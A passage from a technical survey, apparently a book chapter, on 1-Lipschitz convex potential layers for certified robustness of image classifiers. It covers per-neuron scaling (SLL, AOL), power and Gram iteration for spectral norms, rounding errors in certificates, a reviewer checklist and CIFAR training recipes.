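In this stack the Lipschitz bound of 1 is still exact, because the first direction keeps its length. The bound becomes loose when successive layers preserve different directions. If the weight matrices alternate between diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2), and the biases are large enough to keep all neurons active for the inputs of interest, two successive layers have the Jacobian −0.5 I, so twenty layers divide every distance by 1024. A certificate that assumes a constant of 1 then gives a radius 1024 times smaller than the network's actual rate of change in that region would justify.

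Prach and Lampert (2022) describe this in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* as a general weakness of bounding each layer separately. A layer's constant depends on its direction of greatest expansion, and these directions rarely line up from one layer to the next. Meunier and colleagues suspect that the same slack lowers the certified accuracy of their CPL networks.

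### A layer with random weights

Random weights can be used to estimate the contraction at the start of training. Let W be a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Each column has squared length close to n, and ‖W‖ is close to 2√n by a standard result on random matrices. The step size 2/‖W‖² is therefore about 1/(2n).

Suppose half of the ReLUs are active. The mean eigenvalue of a matrix is its trace divided by n. The trace of WDWᵀ is the sum of the squared lengths of the active columns, about (n/2) · n, so its mean eigenvalue is n/2. The mean eigenvalue of J is

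1 − (1/(2n)) · (n/2) = 0.75.

Half of the eigenvalues are exactly 1, because the active columns span only half of the dimensions. The others average 0.5 and range from about −0.46 to 0.96. None comes near −1, because the step size has to be small enough to keep the layer 1-Lipschitz even when all n neurons are active, and only n/2 are active here.

The mean of the squared eigenvalues, which determines how lengths change, is 11/16. A change to the input in a random direction therefore keeps about 83% of its length after one layer, and would keep about 2.4% after twenty layers with independent random weights.

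### One scale per neuron

The example with diag(2, 1) suggests giving each neuron its own step size. Write the step of neuron i as 2/tᵢ and collect the positive numbers tᵢ in a diagonal matrix T. The layer becomes

x ↦ x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* that this layer is 1-Lipschitz whenever T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. This condition means that rᵀ(T − WᵀW)r ≥ 0, or equivalently ‖Wr‖² ≤ rᵀTr, for every vector r.

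The direct proof for the CPL needs only one change. As before, let u and v be the pre-activations of the inputs x and z, and let δ = σ(u) − σ(v). Each neuron satisfies δᵢ² ≤ δᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ). Now divide this inequality by tᵢ before summing over the neurons:

δᵀT⁻¹δ ≤ ⟨T⁻¹δ, Wᵀ(x − z)⟩ = ⟨WT⁻¹δ, x − z⟩.

Write r = T⁻¹δ, so that the left-hand side is rᵀTr. The outputs differ by x − z − 2Wr, and

‖x − z − 2Wr‖² = ‖x − z‖² − 4⟨Wr, x − z⟩ + 4‖Wr‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − 4rᵀ(T − WᵀW)r.

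The last term subtracts something non-negative, which proves the claim. The activation has to meet the same requirements as in the CPL.

The choice T = ‖W‖²I satisfies the condition, because ‖Wr‖² ≤ ‖W‖²‖r‖², and it gives the CPL. For W = diag(2, 1), the matrix WᵀW is diag(4, 1), so T = diag(4, 1) satisfies the condition with nothing to spare. Where both neurons are active, the Jacobian is now

I − 2 · diag(2, 1) · diag(1/4, 1) · diag(2, 1) = −I.

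The shrinkage is gone, and (1, 1) moves to (−1, −1). The same works for any W with non-zero orthogonal columns, because WᵀW is then diagonal and T can equal it. Each active ReLU neuron then reflects the input across a hyperplane, so all eigenvalues of J are 1 or −1. The layer shortens only distances between points on opposite sides of one of these hyperplanes.

Overlapping columns limit how much rescaling can lengthen the steps. Each tᵢ must be at least ‖wᵢ‖², and the largest tᵢ must be at least ‖W‖². The second bound follows from setting r to the vector that W stretches most. No valid T can therefore give every neuron a longer step than the CPL does.

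With ReLU, rescaling adds no functions that a CPL with a step at or below its limit can't already compute. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so we can divide each column wᵢ and bias bᵢ by √tᵢ and write the layer as x − 2W′σ(W′ᵀx + b′), where W′ = WT^(−1/2) and ‖W′‖ ≤ 1. This is a CPL with its step at the limit if ‖W′‖ = 1 and below the limit if ‖W′‖ < 1. In the example, a CPL with W = I computes the same map as the rescaled layer. The benefit of rescaling is that the column lengths no longer have to be balanced through training.

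### One condition for several kinds of layer

The same condition on T also covers layers without a skip connection. If T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite, the linear layer x ↦ WT^(−1/2)x + b is 1-Lipschitz, since

‖WT^(−1/2)v‖² ≤ vᵀT^(−1/2) T T^(−1/2)v = ‖v‖².

Araujo and colleagues use these two results to derive existing layers from different choices of T and to build a new one, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). A semidefinite program (SDP) is an optimization problem that requires certain matrices to be positive semidefinite.

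| Layer | Diagonal entries tᵢ | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ‖W‖² | Linear |
| Orthogonal layers | 1, with WᵀW = I | Linear |
| AOL | sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW | Linear |
| CPL | ‖W‖² | Residual |
| SLL | the same sum as AOL, with weights qⱼ/qᵢ | Residual |

The CPL is thus the residual counterpart of spectral normalization. A linear layer can precede any 1-Lipschitz activation, including MaxMin, but the CPL's residual form still requires more of its activation.

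A further theorem by Araujo and colleagues helps explain why W appears on both sides of the activation. It covers layers of the form Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b) and requires a certain block matrix, whose top-left block is I − HᵀH, to be positive semidefinite. With a full skip connection, H = I, this block is zero. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the blocks beside a zero diagonal block must also be zero, so the condition holds only if the outer matrix G equals −WΛ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix whose non-negative entries scale each neuron.

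The approach grew out of LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole trained network by solving a semidefinite program. LipSDP treats the layers jointly, so it can remove some of the slack that comes from multiplying separate bounds. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) reports that LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds known to be computable in polynomial time, but that nobody has yet scaled it to very large networks. Araujo and colleagues avoid the solver by giving explicit formulas for T, but their condition applies to one layer at a time, so the slack from multiplying the layers' bounds remains.

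### How AOL and SLL choose their scales

Prach and Lampert introduced the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) as a cheap way to rescale the columns of a linear layer. Its scales are

tᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢᵀwⱼ|.

The term j = i contributes ‖wᵢ‖², and every other column adds the size of its overlap with column i. If the columns are orthogonal, only ‖wᵢ‖² remains and the rescaled matrix has orthonormal columns. Prach and Lampert argue that training favours such matrices, because overlapping columns make the bound loose and reduce the range of the layer's outputs. They checked this on one 3 × 3 convolution in a trained network and found that the product of its transposed Jacobian with its Jacobian was close to the identity matrix.

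Araujo and colleagues also show that AOL's T brings the columns of WT^(−1/2) closer to orthonormal than any other T that meets the same row-sum condition, as measured by the Frobenius norm of T^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2) − I. The condition is that every diagonal entry of T − WᵀW is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. (One step of the printed proof is wrong for off-diagonal entries, but the result holds because the rescaled matrix never has a norm above 1.) This condition is stricter than requiring T − WᵀW to be positive semidefinite, so a T that meets only the weaker requirement may do better.

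SLL uses the residual form and adds a positive trainable number qᵢ for each neuron:

tᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢᵀwⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ.

To see that this satisfies the condition for any positive qᵢ, start from

‖Wr‖² ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢᵀwⱼ| |rᵢ| |rⱼ|

and apply the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means to each pair:

|rᵢ| |rⱼ| ≤ ½ ((qⱼ/qᵢ) rᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ) rⱼ²).

Swapping i and j turns one half of the resulting sum into the other, so the total is Σᵢ tᵢrᵢ² = rᵀTr, as required. When all qᵢ are equal, this is Prach and Lampert's proof for AOL. Araujo and colleagues instead use the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its row sums.

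The qᵢ determine how overlapping neurons share the available step. For two neurons with the same weight vector of length 1, the condition becomes 1/t₁ + 1/t₂ ≤ 1. Equal values of q give t₁ = t₂ = 2, while q₁ = 3 and q₂ = 1 give t₁ = 4/3 and t₂ = 4, which lengthens the first neuron's step and shortens the second's.

With ReLU, the qᵢ do not enlarge the set of possible layers, although Araujo and colleagues expect them to make the layer more expressive. Multiplying each wᵢ and bᵢ by qᵢ and then setting every qᵢ to 1 gives the same map. The extra parameters can still affect training, and with an activation such as tanh they can also change which functions the layer can represent.

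The original SLL code computed the ratio qⱼ/qᵢ incorrectly because it divided by qᵢ + 10⁻⁶ to avoid division by zero. This makes tᵢ too small when qᵢ is tiny, and the layer is then no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Suppose the input is a single number and two neurons both have weight 1, no bias and q = 10⁻⁶. The code computes t₁ = t₂ = 1 instead of 2, and the layer maps a positive x to x − 4x = −3x, which triples distances. Hu and colleagues found the mistake, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected accuracies in an erratum. One of their repairs replaces each qᵢ with exp(qᵢ), which is always positive and so needs no added constant.

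### What the scales cost

SLL needs all the inner products between the columns of W. In a dense layer with a d × k matrix, computing these as WᵀW takes about dk² multiplications per training step, while the forward pass takes 2dk for each image. With 4096 neurons and batches of 256 images, the sizes in the largest SLL networks, computing the scales takes about eight times as many multiplications as the forward pass. WᵀW then has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Fifteen such layers need about a gigabyte for these matrices if training keeps them for the backward pass. A CPL can instead estimate ‖W‖ with an iterative method that takes 2dk multiplications per iteration and stores only two vectors.

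Convolutions need much less computation. Prach and Lampert show that one scale per channel is enough, and that it can be computed by convolving the filter with itself and summing absolute values. The amount of computation does not depend on the size of the image. For a 3 × 3 filter with 70 input and 70 output channels, the self-convolution has 5 × 5 × 70 × 70 = 122,500 entries. After training, the scales are fixed in both kinds of layer, and SLL stores only one number per neuron or channel.

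Araujo and colleagues list 105 seconds per training epoch for their largest SLL network and 163 for a CPL network, both with 236 million parameters. The CPL time matches the figure Meunier and colleagues had already published, so the two timings may come from different hardware and don't establish that SLL is faster.

### When SLL's scales are worse than the CPL's

SLL adds up absolute values, so positive and negative overlaps can't cancel in its sum. For example, if W has three columns of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, each pair has inner product −1/2. Then WWᵀ = 1.5 I, so ‖W‖² = 1.5 and the CPL uses tᵢ = 1.5, while SLL with equal q's uses tᵢ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Where all three neurons are active, the CPL's Jacobian is −I, which preserves distances, while SLL's is −0.5 I, which halves them. Other values of q can bring some tᵢ below 2, but only by raising another above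 2.

The same effect is stronger for large random matrices. In the Gaussian example, the inner product of two different columns is typically of size √n. When the q's are equal, summing n absolute values gives SLL a scale of tᵢ ≈ n + 0.8n√n, against 4n for the CPL. SLL's scales are larger once n exceeds about 14, and for n = 2048 they are about nine times as large. The steps are then so short that, with half the neurons active, the mean eigenvalue of J is about 0.97. The layer contracts little, but it also changes its input very little.

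Training can keep the overlaps small, as it did in the AOL convolution, which was initialized as the identity map. But training probably pushes less strongly towards small overlaps in SLL, because a large T shrinks the whole output of a linear layer but only moves a residual layer towards the identity.

The condition is linear in T, so any weighted average of the CPL's T and SLL's T is also valid. Syed and Hu compare similar choices when bounding the Lipschitz constants of feedforward networks and find no general ranking. One of their alternatives treats the diagonal of the matrix separately and bounds only the remainder by its spectral norm. Applied to WᵀW, with the largest eigenvalue of the remainder in place of its norm, this gives diag(4, 1) in the first example and 1.5 I for the three columns in the plane, matching the better of the CPL and SLL results in each case. Like the CPL's T,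 it requires an iterative computation, which SLL's formula avoids.

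## Computing the spectral norm so that the guarantee holds

The step size of a convex potential layer depends on ‖W‖, which a program replaces with an estimate s to get h = 2/s². The layer is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz only if s is at least ‖W‖, though overestimating ‖W‖ makes the step shorter than necessary.

The squared spectral norm ‖W‖² is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which standard routines compute to high accuracy in time that grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size. Meunier and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they justify their approximate method by saying, citing Steinberg, that the spectral norm of a linear operator is NP-hard to compute. The hardness result concerns other operator norms, such as the one that measures inputs by their largest entry and outputs by their Euclidean length. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is also NP-hard, as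 Syed and Hu note, but computing the product of its layers' spectral norms is not. The reason to approximate the norm is speed, since W changes at every training step and the norm has to be recomputed each time.

### Power iteration

Power iteration looks for the direction that W stretches most by applying Wᵀ and W in turn. Meunier and colleagues' Algorithm 1 stores a vector u for each layer, with as many entries as the layer's input. One iteration and the resulting step size are

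v = Wᵀu/‖Wᵀu‖, u = Wv/‖Wv‖, s = ⟨Wᵀu, v⟩, h = 2/s².

Each further iteration multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value and then rescales v to length 1, so v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest singular value.

During training, the layer runs one iteration per step and carries u over to the next. A single iteration from a random start would give a poor estimate, but W changes slowly enough for u to follow the top direction. Before certification, Meunier and colleagues run 100 iterations for each layer, which they need to do only once because W is now fixed. Errors in s during training affect what the network learns, but the certificate depends only on the final weights and step sizes.

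### What an underestimate does to the certificate

Because u = Wv/‖Wv‖, the estimate s equals ‖Wv‖. The vector v has length 1, and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch such a vector, so s cannot exceed ‖W‖. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and an underestimate can break the 1-Lipschitz guarantee.

For W = diag(2, 1), the spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starting from v = (1, 1)/√2 first estimates it as 1.581. After one more iteration v points along (4, 1) and the estimate is 1.955, and after another v points along (16, 1) and the estimate is 1.997. The step size is 2 divided by the square of the estimate, which gives 0.8, 0.523 and 0.5015, all above the limit of 0.5.

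Since the eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1, a step of h = 2/s² with s at or below ‖W‖ gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

2(‖W‖/s)² − 1.

If s is 0.1% too low, the layer's Lipschitz bound is about 1.004. For 85 such layers the product is about 1.40, so every certified radius must be divided by 1.40. The radius of 0.424 in the first worked example drops to 0.302, which is still enough for 72/255 but not for 108/255.

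The network's true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller than the product of the layers' bounds, because the layers' directions of greatest expansion rarely line up. But a certificate has to hold in the worst case that the known bounds allow.

### Why 100 iterations may not be enough

Convergence speed depends on ρ, the second-largest singular value divided by the largest. Each iteration multiplies the ratio of v's second component to its first by ρ², and the error in s is eventually multiplied by ρ⁴ per iteration. For diag(2, 1), ρ is 1/2 and the error falls about sixteenfold per iteration. At ρ = 0.99, the error takes about 57 iterations to fall tenfold.

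Meunier and colleagues state a more cautious rate, ρ per iteration, and add that it does not depend on the starting vector. An exception occurs if v starts at (0, 1) in the example, because it never leaves that direction and s stays at 1. The step size is then 2 and the layer's constant is 7. A random start is almost never exactly orthogonal to the top direction, but the smaller its component in that direction, the longer convergence takes.

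If only the two largest singular values are close together, they do little harm, because s soon lies between them. A large group of singular values just below the largest is worse. Suppose W has one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.995, and v starts with equal components along all 101 directions. After 100 iterations, s is still 0.46% too low. The layer's Lipschitz constant can then reach 1.019, and the product over 85 layers can reach 4.8. The vector carried over from training is probably a much better start than this, but Algorithm 1 doesn't check how good it is.

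### Gram iteration

A method that approaches ‖W‖ from above avoids the problem. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, start from the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Replacing W by its Gram matrix WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one stand out more. Repeating this gives the bounds

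‖W‖_F, ‖WᵀW‖_F^(1/2), ‖(WᵀW)²‖_F^(1/4), …

Every estimate is an upper bound on the spectral norm, so the method can stop at any point. The table compares the two methods for the matrix diag(2, 1). The stretch is the factor by which the layer multiplies lengths along the first direction when both neurons are active.

| Iterations | Power estimate | Stretch | Gram bound | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
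| 0 | 1.581 | 2.2 | 2.236 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 1.09 | 2.031 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 1.006 | 2.001 | 0.998 |

After j Gram products, the bound is (Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where the sᵢ are the singular values of W and p = 2^(j+1). If W has rank r, the sum has r non-zero terms, none above ‖W‖ᵖ, so the bound exceeds ‖W‖ by a factor of at most r^(1/p). For r = 4096 and twelve products, this factor is 1.001, however close together the singular values are. The error is usually far smaller. In the example with a hundred singular values of 0.995, ten products bring the bound to within two millionths of the true norm.

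Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random Gaussian matrices of size 2000 × 1000. Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 15 iterations every time, while power iteration needed at least 90, and up to 5000 for some matrices.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, however, one Gram product takes as many multiplications as 2048 power iterations, and the program has to store the product. This matters little for a calculation done once before certification, but it adds a lot of computation when repeated at every training step of a dense layer. The entries also grow very fast. Ten products turn diag(2, 1) into a matrix with the entry 2¹⁰²⁴, which is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number. Delattre and colleagues therefore divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm and undo the scaling at the end, because the result would otherwise not be an upper bound.

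A practical compromise is to train with power iteration and compute a Gram bound U for each layer afterwards. One can then set h = 2/U² and measure the network's accuracy again, since the new h changes the network slightly. Alternatively, one can keep the trained h. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz if hU² ≤ 2. Otherwise, its Lipschitz constant is at most hU² − 1, and this bound becomes a factor in the product that bounds the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

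### How loose an upper bound can be

Overestimating the spectral norm preserves the Lipschitz guarantee but produces the stretch factors below 1 in the table. When all the neurons involved are active, a bound that is 10% too high reduces the stretch along the top direction from 1 to 0.65, and a bound √2 times the true norm reduces it to 0.

Meunier and colleagues rejected faster but looser bounds because they would make the layer "too contracting". Moderate overestimates do have this effect, but very large ones make the layer do almost nothing, as SLL's scales did for random weights. If the bound U is 16 times the true norm, h‖W‖² is 2/256, and the layer changes the distance between any two inputs by less than 1%.

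### Convolutions

A 3 × 3 convolution with 70 input and 70 output channels has 44,100 weights. The matrix that applies it to a 32 × 32 feature map (the grid of values that one layer passes to the next) has 71,680 rows and columns, and over five billion entries. Power iteration can run without building this matrix because it only applies Wᵀ and W, which in a convolutional CPL are a convolution and the corresponding transposed convolution, both standard in PyTorch. The stored vector u is a whole feature map, and an iteration takes about as much computation as passing one image through the layer.

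The norm is that of the whole convolution, so it depends on the size of the feature map as well as on the filter. Consider a filter with three weights of 1 sliding along a line of n pixels, with zeros beyond the ends. Its norm is 1 + 2cos(π/(n + 1)), which is 2.879 for 8 pixels and 2.991 for 32. If the norm for 8 pixels were used on 32, the layer's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.16. Some earlier work on spectral normalization reshaped the filter into a small matrix and took that matrix's norm, which here is √3 ≈ 1.732. With that value, the layer's constant would be almost 5.

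The computation also depends on padding, the rule for filling in values beyond the edge of the image. With circular padding, the image wraps around, and the Fourier transform splits the convolution into small matrices, as in the Cayley layer. The norm of the convolution is the largest of their norms. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all of these matrices in parallel. For the convolutions of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, this took 0.039 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for an exact method that computes all singular values. Both methods gave the same bound for the whole network.

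Most image networks use zero padding instead. Delattre and colleagues found that their circular bound was above the zero-padding reference in every layer of the ResNet-18. This doesn't always hold. On a line of three pixels, the filter (−1, 2, −1) has norm 3 with circular padding and 3.414 with zero padding. For filters of width 3, computing the circular norm on a grid one pixel larger in each dimension fixes this. The extra row and column of zeros stop opposite edges from interacting, so the zero-padded convolution is part of the larger circular one and can't have a greater norm.

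An upper bound can also fail because of how it is computed. An earlier bound for convolutions takes the smallest of four norms of reshaped filters. This is a valid upper bound if the norms are exact, but the implementation estimates them by power iteration. For one layer of the ResNet-18, it returned 2.03, below Delattre and colleagues' reference value of 2.05. In a CPL, that difference would allow a Lipschitz constant of 1.04.

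Delattre and colleagues also used Gram iteration during training, in a penalty on large norms. With this penalty, an epoch of ResNet-18 training on CIFAR-10 took 31.9 seconds, compared with 11.4 without it and 95.0 with a penalty based on power iteration for zero-padded convolutions. These timings come from ordinary residual networks, but they suggest that computing a safe bound at every training step is practical for convolutional CPLs.

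### Formally verified certifiers

Even a correct method can have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues that bounds a network's sensitivity by multiplying spectral norms. One was in the power iteration, which added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero. This made its spectral norm estimates too low for layers with small weights.

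To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8682 of the 10,000 images. The second bug caused the program to certify, at every radius, any output whose scores were all equal.

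Their own certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. The correctness proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. On an MNIST network, the certifier certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, only slightly fewer than the 95.76% certified by Leino and colleagues' program. However, the exact arithmetic was so slow that computing the bounds for a small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

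This certifier can't check a CPL network because it handles only dense ReLU layers without biases and doesn't support convolutions or skip connections. Using the triangle inequality to add skip connections would not be enough, because it only bounds each CPL's Lipschitz constant by 3. A verified certifier for CPLs would need a formal proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz and a verified check that hU² ≤ 2.

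### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but networks usually run in 32-bit floating point. Rounding can affect a certificate both in the network itself and in the calculation of the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding in the radius calculation can make the certified radius slightly too large, and describes attacks that find adversarial examples within that radius. The proposed defence is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

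Exact fractions remove rounding errors from the calculation, but the network itself still runs in floating point. It is therefore not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in Lipschitz bounds does not always absorb these errors. For three networks that Tobler and colleagues' certifier had handled, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii.

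Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases don't enter the Lipschitz bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values cause rounding errors that can be larger than the scores. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but Murray refuted 24 certificates at radius 0.3. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the count was 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. The same kind of manipulation is a concern for CPLs, because their biases don't enter the Lipschitz bound either.

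Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error over the whole perturbation ball and require a correspondingly larger margin. Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic bounds each spectral norm, adding an upper limit on its own rounding error at every step. This cut the norm computation for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. On that network, the larger margins reduced the share of test images both correct and certified from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the actual deviation from a 64-bit run raised it to 27.52%. The standard method lost less than 4 percentage points on the other five networks, but it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

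The theory covers dense layers with biases, and Murray thinks it probably covers zero-padded convolutions too. It does not cover skip connections, because adding the input to the branch introduces a rounding error that the bound leaves out. Murray expects that one extra term in the bound would account for this error. Until someone derives that term, a CPL certificate holds for the network in exact arithmetic, but it holds for the running program only if we assume that rounding errors are small compared with the margin.

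### A checklist for reviewers

These checks apply to any claimed certificate for a CPL network:

- **Fixed step sizes.** Confirm that every h is a stored constant. Algorithm 1 returns a new u each time it runs, so a program that keeps iterating during evaluation may apply slightly different networks to the clean and the perturbed image.
- **An upper bound on each norm.** Compute U independently, by Gram iteration or another method that cannot fall below ‖W‖, and check hU² ≤ 2. If the claim rests on power iteration alone, ask for results from several random starts and whether s was still rising when it stopped. Good answers make the claim more plausible but do not prove it.
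- **The right convolution.** The norm has to match the feature-map size, stride and padding that the network uses at that layer.
- **Small added constants.** Adding 10⁻⁶ to s² in h = 2/s² is safe, since it shortens the step. Adding it to a vector's length inside power iteration can lower s.
- **The rest of the network.** Pooling, changes of dimension and the final layer all need bounds too. So does the preprocessing: dividing pixel values by 0.25 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 4.
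- **Ties.** A tie between the top two scores must give a certified radius of zero.
- **Precision.** Ask which number format the network runs in, and compare its scores with a 64-bit run. Look for unusually large biases, and count the images whose margins exceed the threshold by no more than the observed differences.
- **An attack at the certified radius.** One verified success refutes the certificate. A failed attack proves nothing, but it is a cheap way to catch gross errors.

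## Building and training a classifier from these layers

A convex potential layer returns a vector of the same length as its input, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has to turn 3072 pixel values into ten scores. W is a d × k matrix, where d is the input length and only k, the number of neurons inside the layer, can be chosen freely, so enlarging W does not change the output length. Meunier and colleagues change it with simple fixed operations between the layers. Each operation is 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network is still 1-Lipschitz.

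### Changing the dimension

An image has three colour channels, but the smallest network of Meunier and colleagues works with 45, so it appends 42 channels of zeros. This padding preserves the distance between two images because they still differ only in their original entries. The first convolutional CPL can then put nonzero values in the added channels, because its correction Wσ(Wᵀx + b) has entries in all 45.

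Pooling makes the feature maps smaller by summarizing small windows of pixels. Max pooling keeps the largest entry of each window. If a and b are the contents of one window for two different inputs, then

|max a − max b| ≤ maxᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ‖a − b‖.

When the windows do not overlap, summing the squared differences over all windows shows that max pooling is 1-Lipschitz. This argument fails when they overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, up to four windows share an entry. If that entry is the largest in all four, changing it slightly changes four outputs by the same amount, so the Lipschitz constant is √4 = 2.

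Average pooling over p × p windows shrinks distances. If a and b are the values of two inputs in the same window, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that their averages differ by at most ‖a − b‖/p, so plain 4 × 4 pooling divides every distance by at least 4. Trockman and Kolter multiply the result by p, which brings the Lipschitz constant back up to 1. The scaled version preserves differences that are constant across each window and removes those that average to zero. For another network, they avoid this loss by moving each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels. This only rearranges the entries, so it preserves all distances but quadruples the number of channels.

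The last reduction is truncation, which keeps only the first entries of a vector. A squared distance is a sum of squares over entries, so dropping entries cannot increase it. A 45-channel network could, for example, average over 4 × 4 windows, flatten the resulting 45 × 8 × 8 = 2880 values, pass the first 2048 to the dense CPLs and use ten of their outputs as the class scores. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) compares several layer types, including CPLs, in networks that also change the number of channels by appending zeros and keeping only the first channels.

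### Normalizing the last layer

Truncation assigns each class a fixed coordinate of the final feature vector g(x). A network can instead learn a weight vector vᵢ for each class i. The score for class i is then vᵢᵀg(x) + cᵢ, where cᵢ is a bias.

Earlier orthogonal networks required these weight vectors to be orthonormal. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) object that turning one vector forces the others to turn, so learning about one class disturbs what the network has learned about the others. With 100 classes, each vector must stay orthogonal to 99 others. In their experiments, removing the constraint entirely led to long weight vectors and smaller certificates. As a compromise, they propose last-layer normalization, which divides each vᵢ by its length and leaves its direction free.

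The scores as a whole are then no longer guaranteed to be a 1-Lipschitz function of the image, and dividing the margin by √2 is no longer valid. The radius has to come from the second version of Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate, which uses the distances between the weight vectors. For a predicted class y, it is

the smallest value of (f_y(x) − fᵢ(x)) / ‖v_y − vᵢ‖ over all other classes i.

Suppose the feature is a single number t = 0.3 and the two classes have weights 1 and −1. The scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.6. The certified radius is the margin divided by the distance between the weights, |1 − (−1)| = 2, which gives 0.3. Dividing by √2 would give 0.424, which is too large because lowering t by 0.3 produces a tie. For two unit weight vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, the distance is 1, so the same margin gives a radius of 0.6. Truncation corresponds to orthonormal weight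 vectors, so its divisor is always √2.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, this change raised the clean accuracy of a 15-layer SOC network by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71. Meunier and colleagues use it for all their CIFAR-100 networks, but their paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10. According to the caption of the main results table, no CIFAR-10 network uses it, while according to the caption of the batch-size table, all of them do. The two tables give nearly the same numbers for the same networks. Anyone reproducing the CIFAR-10 results may need to try both.

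### Four sizes and one recipe

The networks apply all convolutional CPLs first and the dense ones after them. The conference version of the paper lists four sizes:

| | CPL-S | CPL-M | CPL-L | CPL-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional CPLs | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Channels | 45 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Dense CPLs | 7 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Features per dense CPL | 2048 | 2048 | 4096 | 4096 |

The earlier preprint by Meunier and colleagues lists the same accuracies and training times but different sizes for the two largest networks: 90 convolutional layers with 60 channels and 15 dense layers for CPL-L, and 120 convolutional layers with 70 channels and 15 dense layers for CPL-XL. The time per epoch rises by a factor of 1.75 from CPL-L to CPL-XL. The arithmetic in the convolutions would rise by a factor of about 1.8 with the preprint's sizes and 2.5 with the conference sizes. This slightly favours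 the preprint, but running time does not follow arithmetic closely enough to settle which sizes are correct. The parameter count does not help either, because fifteen square dense layers with 4096 features have 252 million weights, more than the total of 236 million that Araujo and colleagues list for CPL-XL.

The training recipe follows Trockman and Kolter closely:

- **Data:** random crops and horizontal flips of the training images.
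- **Optimizer:** Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. A piecewise triangular schedule raises the rate linearly and then lowers it again.
- **Length:** 200 epochs with batches of 256 images.
- **Loss:** a margin loss with parameter 0.7.
- **Step sizes:** one power iteration per layer and training step, with backpropagation treating the vectors u and v as constants.

Each reported result is the average of three training runs. With 50,000 training images, the recipe takes about 39,000 steps, far fewer than the 200,000 that Meunier and colleagues call typical when they justify running a single power iteration per step.

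Weight decay would do little to limit what a CPL with ReLU can compute. Multiplying W and b by the same positive number leaves the layer unchanged, because the step size cancels the factor.

The recipe leaves out batch normalization because batch normalization rescales its input by a data-dependent factor that can exceed 1. It also leaves out dropout, which it may not need. According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it.

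### Why the loss needs a target margin

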